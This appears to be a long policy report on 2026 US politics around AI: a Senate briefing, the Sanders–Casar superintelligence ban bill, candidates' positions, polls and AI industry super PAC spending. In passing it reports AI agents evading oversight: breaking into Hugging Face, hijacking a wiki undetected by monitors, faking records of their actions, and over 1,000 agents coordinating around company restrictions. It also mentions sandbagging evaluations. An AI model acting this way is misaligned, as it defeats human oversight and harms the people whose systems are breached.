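The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. According to Common Dreams, he has given a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. Tegmark had already spoken at Sanders' April panel, and his institute had published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and could give senators an independent account of what OpenAI's models had done.

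Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The Next Web contrasted this with the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums, where executives told senators what rules they could accept. Leaving the companies out gave senators an hour with three speakers who had no product to sell but were already worried about AI. Senators would have had to find the case against a pause elsewhere.

The Next Web thought Cotra's evidence could be the most useful. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. Every monitoring system missed it, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. A senator could conclude from this that companies need independent monitoring, a much easier step than halting AI development.

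The session was an informal briefing with no official transcript, although Common Dreams called it a hearing. Privacy may have made it easier for senators to ask basic questions or admit doubts, but it also makes the briefing hard to assess. The briefing was bipartisan in that Sanders invited both parties, but no list of attendees seems to have become public, so it is unclear how many senators came or whether any were Republicans.

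Tegmark seems to be the only participant who has given a public account of the briefing. Three days after it, he told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He wanted an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines. Tegmark was well placed to judge how the briefing was received, but he has campaigned on AI risk for years and had good reason to report progress. No senator appears to have said publicly that the briefing changed their mind.

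The briefing is therefore only weak evidence against Galbraith. It took place five weeks after the article, so it could not show what senators had been doing in August. Sanders also organised it himself, which makes it better evidence of his persistence than of his colleagues' interest. Strong Republican attendance would have been better evidence, but it would still have been hard to attribute to Sanders' August letter. By then, warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed members of Congress, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Sanders himself pointed his colleagues to Coxon's post when he invited them.

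## The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders had threatened Senate action, and on 3 September he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Casar, who had asked only for hearings on 10 August, was now proposing a law that would stop the companies' most advanced work.

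### From the announcement to the bill text

MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but that day his office called it "forthcoming" and released only a short summary. Sanders and Casar unveiled the full text on 23 September. Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described this one as "as-yet unnumbered".

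The three weeks in between matter because the central definition changed.

### What the bill would ban permanently

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, defined superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first was a system that showed, or could "easily be modified" to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

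The word "match" made the first definition very broad. Researchers usually call a system that equals people artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and reserve "superintelligence" for one that surpasses them. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, a law with the summary's wording would have banned Astra and required the new agency to supervise its destruction.

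The bill text is narrower. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion leaves open which humans the system must beat. A model may beat the average adult at most tasks years before it beats the best specialists, so the choice could decide whether the ban applies to the next generation of models or to much later ones.

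The second definition avoids that comparison but is harder to test, because nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to judge from lesser abilities, which the bill lists as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

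Accounts differ on how the bill would treat systems with such traits. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on them, while Stan presented self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents had already faked records of their actions that summer. A ban based on deception alone would outlaw some existing models, but if deception is a warning sign, the agency could let a company remove the dangerous ability and keep the model. The September summary supports the milder reading, since it puts the agency in charge of removing abilities such as resisting shutdown commands. But the press release issued with it listed systems with that ability among those the bill would ban.

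### What it would pause, and for how long

The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors defined by the amount of computation used in training. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion). The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The threshold is not high by 2026 standards, as outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above it. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it would stop work on far more than the few most powerful models.

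Officials can check fairly easily whether a model exceeds a computation threshold, but the threshold is a rough guide to danger. The Arc Institute trained the DNA models behind its new viruses with far less computation than the threshold. The pause would not have covered those models, although Sanders had opened his August letter with the viruses. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss more models over time unless the new agency could change it.

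The pause would start at once and end when the agency was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan. It would have no fixed end date, and the president would have a lot of control over its length. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules, while one who favoured it could leave posts empty. The Senate could also prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the agency's leaders.

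### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The new agency would be a cabinet department, like Defense or Treasury. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes its job as policing the AI industry. A board of AI experts would advise it.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reported. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. In between, the department would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities. It would supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

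The bill's main advantage over Trump's June order and Hawley and Blumenthal's ban on deploying unassessed systems is that officials would monitor models during development. Neither of the other measures would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Under Sanders' bill, officials would already have been monitoring that test, though they might still have missed the break-in.

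People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government forces a company to dissolve. The summary lists no fines. Dissolution would frighten a company that could treat a fine as a business expense, but a government might hesitate to dissolve a firm whose products millions of people and many public bodies rely on, which would weaken the deterrent.

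The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom had the same aim. But the American ban and pause would not depend on any other country acting.

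### How a company would train a new model under the bill

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold, on 10,000 chips. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI chip from 2023, so together they perform about 4 × 10^18 a second. The training run would reach the threshold in about 29 days and finish in just under five months.

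If the bill became law before the company started training the model, the company could not train it. It could train a model using one tenth of the computation, or 5 × 10^24 operations, as long as that model did not meet either definition of superintelligence. It could presumably also keep selling its existing models, since Sanders and Casar proposed to pause development rather than use.

After the department had opened and written its rules, the company would apply for a charter and submit its plan for the larger model. If officials accepted the plan, the company could start training while they monitored the work. If tests in the third month showed that the model could carry out cyberattacks without permission, the company would have to remove that ability under the department's supervision. This could be the hardest step, because developers often struggle to remove an ability completely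 without damaging related ones, and a model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at attacking it.

If the company succeeded, it would still need final approval before releasing the model. If the model exceeded human performance in most tasks, the department would instead supervise its destruction. A company that feared this result might stop training early. It might also try to make the model look weaker in tests than it was, so the department would need its own evaluators who could detect this.

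### How the bill differed from the August letter

The bill answered most of the questions that Sanders had left open when he wrote to the three chief executives.

| | Letter of 10 August | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily | Everyone in the United States, by law |
| What must stop | "AI development", undefined | Superintelligence permanently; models trained with 10^25 operations or more temporarily |
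| What would end the pause | Not stated | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Consequence of refusing | Unspecified action in the Senate | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| Other countries | Addressed only to American companies | Agreements and export controls |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that the bill would also bind Google, xAI and every other American developer. The bill is stricter than the letter as well, because Sanders had not asked the chief executives to give up anything permanently.

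### Sanders' case for the ban

Sanders based his argument mainly on the industry's admissions. He told reporters on 23 September that if company leaders acknowledged they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them make their products "even more advanced". He feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and also saw dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system.

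Sanders had better evidence in September than in August, because investigators had by then described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. His office quoted some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". The agents' actions are stronger evidence of what they were trying to achieve than this eerie wording, which shows little because language models imitate the many styles in the text they learn from.

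His office weakened the argument by citing the companies' old promises, including the one Anthropic had withdrawn. It weakened it further by saying that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them, although OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

Casar's arguments were more about regulation. He said AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for the department, since regulators approve aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because those regulators exist to let safe products reach the public. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons fits the ban better.

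Some of the industry's staff agreed with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for Google, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path, the Associated Press reported. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand the technology, though it does not show what most of their colleagues think.

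### Objections to the bill

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, responded to the announcement at once, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" and saying more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar also hoped for medical breakthroughs, and his answer was that the bill would leave many systems alone. That is a good answer for specialised tools like the Arc Institute's, but less so for general-purpose models, which scientists increasingly use too and which the pause would freeze at their current level. For those models, the dispute depends on how much extra benefit the next ones would bring and how dangerous they would be, and neither side offered an estimate.

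*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November, attacked the bill's definitions. It argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is a serious problem if the precursor traits are grounds for a ban, and Casar's description of them suggests they are. The sponsors could fix it by stating that the traits trigger closer supervision and reserving the ban for systems that meet one of the two main definitions.

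Trump opposed slowing AI down at all. On 22 September, the day before the bill's unveiling, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said. He had also decided to call all AI "superintelligence", the term Sanders was using for the kind of AI he wanted to criminalize. Sanders replied that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

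Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This is the strongest objection, because a foreign developer could catch up while American companies waited for the new department. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Casar also pointed to Cold War agreements in a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

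The example supports a treaty better than it supports the bill. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles together and inspected each other's sites. Reagan did not give up the American missiles before negotiating. Sanders' February answer, that nobody should race to build an AI that destroys the planet, is convincing as an argument against superintelligence, but less so as an argument for a pause that would begin at a level of computation companies passed in 2023.

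Few Democrats criticised the bill directly, but several preferred something milder. On the day of the unveiling, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Liccardo had opposed Sanders' data centre moratorium in a February opinion piece, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), arguing that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules. By September he was leading the Democrats who wanted Congress to stay in session for AI safeguards, so he had become much more open to regulation, though not to a halt.

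Democrats also had other bills to support. On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft was stronger. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out rules for developers of the most advanced models and a role for independent organisations that would verify their safety. Democrats could support either bill and say they had acted on AI without voting to stop it.

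Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had reservations about the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that he wanted "a more measured approach".

### Sponsors, committees and whether it was a messaging bill

Sanders sponsored the bill in the Senate and Casar in the House. Neither appears to have announced any other sponsor, and Forkast, a trade publication, noted in early September that the proposal had no cosponsors. Outside Congress, interest in AI legislation extended to the right. On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington that the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also attended.

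No committee referral seems to have become public either. The Senate sent Sanders' data centre bill to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, according to the bill's text (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The new bill could go there too, or to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles the organisation of the government. Ted Cruz chaired Commerce and Rand Paul chaired Homeland Security, and neither was likely to hold a hearing on a bill to create a new department with power over private companies.

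The Next Web had predicted in August that Sanders could deliver only messaging bills before the election, and this was one. He unveiled it six weeks before election day, after the House had left for recess, with no Republican sponsor and no realistic way to get 60 votes in the Senate. Forkast called it "a legislative marker". Axios wrote that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

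Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it now.

Sanders and Casar nevertheless wrote a more detailed bill than sending a message required, since a one-page ban would have earned much the same headlines. The bill includes a threshold, a licensing system and a condition for ending the pause, and they narrowed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Casar called it "a simple proposal", but a bill that would create a cabinet department is hardly simple. The detail gives other members something specific to amend, and it gives the sponsors a text to reintroduce when the new Congress meets in January.

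## AI in the candidates' campaigns

Sanders had almost no chance of passing a law before the election, but he could still affect what candidates promised voters. On the day he sent his August letter, Axios reported that he was raising pressure on the AI industry ahead of the elections and that his "progressive playbook" was already shaping how some candidates spoke about AI. It called a law unlikely in that Congress, especially if a progressive led the effort. It expected messaging bills and public pressure, then investigations and subpoenas if Democrats won a chamber.

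The forecast about legislation was correct. Congress passed no pause before the election, and the bill Sanders unveiled in September was a messaging bill. The claim about candidates is harder to check because the article named no candidates. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), a column published the same day, was much less favorable to the party. It argued that proposals from the left "haven't gained traction with the broader caucus" and that voters had no idea what most Democrats wanted to do about AI. Both articles could be right if Sanders had influenced a few candidates but not the party as a whole.

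### The five progressives Axios named in May

On 29 May, Axios had made its case for a progressive message in *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). The article named five influential progressives: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine. They talked about data centres, jobs and the industry's political money. The article did not mention an AI pause.

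Platner was the only one of the five who did not already sit in Congress, so he was the best test of whether Sanders was influencing new candidates. The two men had shared a stage over the Memorial Day weekend, where Sanders said the function of AI and robotics was "to replace human labor". Platner had not yet published an AI policy, though Axios predicted that his closeness to Sanders and Khanna would inform it. Warren had proposed taxing AI companies and data centres that week, but she had wanted to break up the big technology companies for years and probably did not need Sanders to suggest the tax.

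In May, Khanna still would not support a data centre moratorium, a refusal Axios called his biggest break from Sanders. By 23 August he had told Axios that he supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said data centres had been "shoved down the throats of communities". All three states are main battlegrounds in presidential elections, and Axios counted Khanna among the possible candidates for 2028. He did not directly address Sanders' call to halt the technology. In September he went further and called for a ban on AI that improves itself.

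Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders' closest partner on AI, led the data centre bill in the House but would not publicly support the AI pause he was asking for on 10 August. Her chief of staff declined to comment when Axios asked about halting AI technology.

### Michigan, where both Senate candidates wanted to slow AI

Sanders' influence is clearest in the campaign of Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee. Gibbons (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*, reported on 9 June that AI had become a point of dispute in the Democratic primary. El-Sayed wanted the public to own a stake in technology companies, while his rivals proposed guardrails.

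Later that month El-Sayed published a plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), that named Sanders as a source. It supported Sanders' bill to transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to the public, and proposed going "one step further" by having the public appoint or elect a majority of the board at every company developing the most advanced AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell their controlling interests in such companies. His campaign edited the page in September, so the wording may have changed, but Gibbons' report confirms that he was already campaigning for public ownership in June.

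El-Sayed endorsed the pause later. Common Dreams reported this on 10 September, a month after Sanders' letter, in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). The next day he told students at Michigan State University, "We need to all hit pause". According to the Associated Press report *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026), he wanted to halt research on the most advanced systems and create a new regulator. He also wanted to ban using AI to deny medical care, make hiring and firing decisions, or fire a weapon.

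Sanders had asked for a pause first, and El-Sayed had already borrowed one of his proposals. But El-Sayed spoke out in the same week that current and former Anthropic researchers warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He may have taken the idea from Sanders and been prompted to speak by the researchers' warning. Gibbons' June headline had quoted him on the risk of "human demise", so he was worried about extinction before the letter.

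But El-Sayed's emphasis changed over the summer. His June plan began with who controls AI and who profits from it. The plan he released on 13 October, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026), began with security breaches, "most notably" the one at Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026), he called for a ban on dangerous AI models and protection for whistleblowers. Sanders had similarly shifted from ownership and jobs to loss of control a few months earlier.

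El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted to slow AI down. In August Axios listed him as a supporter of a one-year moratorium on new data centres. On 14 September he wrote on X that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government and its partners could put stricter rules in place. This was a weaker demand than El-Sayed's, since a company can slow down without stopping, but it applied to AI itself and not only to data centres.

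Colvin reported that Rogers wrote his post two days after Amodei warned that AI development should slow. As a Republican in a close race, Rogers had little reason to follow Sanders and some reason to stay close to Trump, who had called such warnings a "HOAX". His statement is therefore good evidence that a candidate could come to favour a slowdown without Sanders' influence.

### Pennsylvania, Georgia and New York

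In Pennsylvania's race for governor, candidates from both parties also moved in the same direction, though mainly on data centres. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, at first welcomed them but later retreated. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* treated his retreat, and a similar one by Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, as perhaps the clearest sign of Sanders' impact. But Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, gave the magazine a simpler explanation: "They underestimated the public anger." Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, also supported a "pause", by which she meant a pause in building data centres, so a headline about a candidate's "pause" could easily mislead.

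By August, Shapiro's administration was criticising "irresponsible" data centres. On 17 September he gave a speech on AI itself, calling for federal rules that would require independent oversight and more transparency and "prioritize safety above all else". He acknowledged that a state had limited power over a global technology. Colvin did not report any call for a pause.

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in Georgia, which Trump won in 2024, took a similar position in stronger language. At a rally on the weekend of 12 September, he said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and lead the world towards an AI treaty. Sanders also wanted a treaty. Ossoff blamed "an ancient establishment, barely capable of email" for failing to understand AI, though Sanders, whose lead he was following, had just turned 85.

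Four days later Cait Conley, the Democratic candidate in New York's closely contested 17th district, told a rally she would ban data centres that power AI, and the audience cheered. Colvin noted that nobody there directly mentioned the wider technology or its risks, although those risks were in the national news that week. Conley's promise was close to Sanders' March bill, but it did not imply support for what he asked for in August.

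### Sanders' influence and the voters' own complaints

The order of events suggests that candidates who criticise data centres are responding to voters rather than following Sanders. According to Axios, criticising data centres was a winning message for Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia in the 2025 elections for governor. Those elections took place in November, a month before Sanders backed a moratorium. The New Republic, which admired his campaign, also wrote that he drew on opposition that existed before he took up the issue.

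Some Republicans have also criticised AI, although few would want voters to think they were following a democratic socialist. In February, Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026) reported that several Democrats were echoing Sanders' criticism of concentrated power in technology, while some Republicans were making their own criticisms about jobs and energy costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that populists in both parties wanted to rein in AI. It expected Sanders' data centre bill to fail but said the bill reflected how positions were hardening before the midterms.

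Candidates also had reasons to discuss AI that were unrelated to Sanders or data centres. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic strategist working on House and Senate races, told Axios for *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) that younger Democrats understood how AI would "change how their kids grow up". The AI industry's political groups also made AI "a more visible issue for voters" by raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

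Sanders' clearest contribution was to supply proposals that sympathetic candidates could adopt, as El-Sayed did with public ownership before the August letter. The letter itself had much less visible effect. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about it within two weeks, and none supported his proposal. Several Democrats later called for a slowdown in mid-September, after people in the AI industry had asked for one.

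Kamala Harris did not respond to Axios in August, but in September she wrote that "We must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development" and pointed out that industry leaders had supported the idea over the weekend. In *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, an opinion piece first published by the conservative Federalist, Lyman (2026) quoted her alongside Barack Obama, Pete Buttigieg, Jeffries and Khanna, and suspected that the party had handed out talking points. A simpler explanation is that they were all reacting to the same news, as Rogers did on the Republican side.

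The research firm Upswing analysed nearly 30,000 X posts by 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office, from 1 January to 15 October. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases over the year, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). The releases mentioned only jobs and the economy more often.

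Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the count. The count covered all technology, and the most frequent subjects included banning phones in schools, which has little to do with AI. It measured how often politicians raised a subject, not what they wanted done. It is good evidence that Democrats were paying more attention to technology, but it doesn't indicate whether they were moving towards a pause.

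### What the polls measured

Voters had many complaints about AI, and pollsters asked about several of them.

| Pollster | Date | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Reported in spring 2026 | Americans | AI's effect on their own lives | 55% expected "more harm than good"; 34% thought the benefits outweighed the costs |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | US adults | Growing use of AI in daily life | About half were "more concerned than excited" |
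| Pew Research Center, separate poll | June 2026 | US adults | Jobs over the next 20 years | About 70% expected AI to cause losses, 7 points more than in 2024 |
| Fox News | Reported in August 2026 | Voters | An AI data centre in their own community | 70% opposed one |
| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Nearly 1,500 voters | The risk of AI causing harm | Most took it seriously |

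The articles that cited these polls gave a sample size only for the last one and mostly paraphrased the questions. This makes the figures less reliable, because small changes in wording can change people's answers on a subject they are still learning about. The polls were still broadly consistent in finding that most Americans were uneasy about AI and that a large majority did not want its data centres nearby.

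None of these results measures support for an AI pause. Someone who opposes a local data centre may be worried about noise, water or electricity bills, and may not mind the company building it in another state. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may want a tax and a retraining programme rather than a pause. Even a voter who fears a catastrophe may prefer compulsory testing or a treaty, as Shapiro and Ossoff apparently did. People can also be both worried and hopeful about AI. YouGov noted in its headline for the September poll that many Americans expected big benefits from it.

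Some Democrats thought the opposition to data centres was about more than the buildings. Casar told Semafor that he saw the local backlash as "tremors" of something bigger. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a congressional primary that summer after AI companies spent heavily against him, told Colvin that data centres were "the first time that AI is meeting democracy". His theory was that people put all their worries about AI into fighting data centres because they can object to a building at a planning meeting but cannot vote on how a company trains a model.

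Bores' theory is plausible and would explain why opposition spread so quickly. But both men wanted stricter rules for AI, which gave them a motive to see large hidden demand for such rules. The column on Democrats' missing AI strategy was more cautious, arguing that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the link between data centres and electricity costs. A pollster could test the theory by asking the same people why they opposed a data centre and whether they would support a halt to AI development, preferably after telling them that China might continue. Without such a poll, candidates could only guess how voters would react to a pause, even where promising to block a data centre was safe.

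In the September poll, likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI. Rishi Bharwani, the US director of Reset Tech, told Mills and Curi that the issue had begun as a "jump ball" and that Democrats were now "taking a meaningful advantage". Colvin described a widening gap between the parties' supporters, with Democrats becoming more alarmed about AI over the past few years and Republicans less. This helped Democrats who wanted to campaign on the issue, but made it harder to win the votes of the 13 Republican senators needed for a pause.

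Republican politicians were divided. Mills and Curi described them as caught between worried voters and a president who embraced the industry. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had been among the loudest supporters of state regulation, and Rogers had even asked for a slowdown. Voters who disliked AI could find candidates who agreed with them in either party.

### Democrats who thought a pause was a mistake

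Some Democrats had wanted the party to welcome AI. According to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025), they argued that the United States had to beat China and that Democrats should try to win the jobs that came with data centres. The centrist New Democrat Coalition had taken a similar approach in its "Innovation Agenda" of July 2025. According to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025), the coalition accepted the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation but claimed to put middle-class workers at the centre. A pause would work against both aims by delaying AI products and weakening the reason to build data centres.

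This position lost support as data centres became unpopular and AI agents broke into other companies' systems. By September even senior Democrats who did not want to stop AI were asking for controls on it. Obama said "we can't stuff AI back in a box" but urged Washington to draft laws on safety, jobs and children. Klobuchar told Semafor she wanted "commonsense guardrails" and said Congress had to act without delay. The policy disagreement was now about how much to slow AI down and through what kind of law.

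When Axios approached Democrats in August about halting AI, Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, gave the most direct reply and the only one that offered something of a critique. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. That was a fair question about Sanders' letter, though the September bill later answered it. Emanuel said the time should go into a plan for "America's energy needs", so he seems to have been thinking mostly about data centres.

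Others objected on political grounds. A House Democratic staffer told Axios in January that "the Bernie Sanders road" of condemning data centres might have an advantage but carried just as much risk, because Democrats could look as "myopic and one-sided" as Republicans. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a choice between a populist message about workers and billionaires and a friendlier approach to innovation. Some Democrats also feared losing more support in Silicon Valley, where many executives had already moved towards Trump.

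Futurism (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that party strategists had advised Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI interests. Colvin found that candidates in many local races feared the kind of spending that Bores had faced. Shakir told The New Republic that this explained why more Democrats were not speaking out. Their silence is hard to interpret, because fear of attack advertisements would give a candidate who privately supported a pause the same reason to avoid the subject as one who thought it foolish.

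Juleanna Glover, who advises chief executives and once advised Elon Musk, argued more openly that Democrats should leave the technology giants alone. She did so in *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), published a week after Sanders' letter. She had tried to persuade Joe Biden's 2020 campaign to call Musk, who was starting to complain about Biden, but it ignored her. Musk later spent heavily to elect Trump, so her warning about making enemies deserves some attention, but her work for chief executives gives her an interest in giving this advice.

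The progressive pollster Adam Carlson thought Democrats were "overly cautious". He imagined Vance becoming the first major presidential candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to support a data centre moratorium, which would make every Democrat who followed look slow. Two Republicans, Rogers and Garrity, had already taken that position. But Carlson's warning was about data centres, and a Democrat could have acted on it without supporting an AI pause.

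On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Sanders told Wu that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now". Many already were. Shapiro had given his speech on AI six days earlier, and Ossoff and Harris had spoken before that. Sanders had told The New Republic in the spring that the country needed "to have that kind of discussion", and by September it was under way. But he still had no candidates who wanted his remedy. El-Sayed had come closest by calling for a halt to research on the most advanced systems. His Republican opponent also wanted AI to slow down.

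## AI industry money and the midterm results

The AI money that made some candidates wary of the subject came mainly from two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First. They wanted different laws and spent heavily against each other, but neither was campaigning for a pause.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed it. It planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25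 million each.

The network has one arm for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so it is hard to tell how much the whole network raised. In April the network announced a total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking political spending by technology companies, lists $75.1 million for the network's political committees. Some of the difference may have gone to the nonprofit. The lower figure is more reliable because the committees must report their donations to the government, and a group that hopes to intimidate its opponents benefits from announcing a large total.

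Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. In February Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments developed AI policy. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

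Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) in the Intercept. The condition matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns.

Several smaller groups were also involved. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists, wanted stronger regulation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave more than $400 million, the most of any donor in the midterms, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Musk had many other interests in the elections, and the usual totals for AI money exclude his donations.

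### What the $250 million total includes

The most widely quoted total is $250 million, which combines spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of that, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Stan, citing White's tracker, put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, less than a third of the total.

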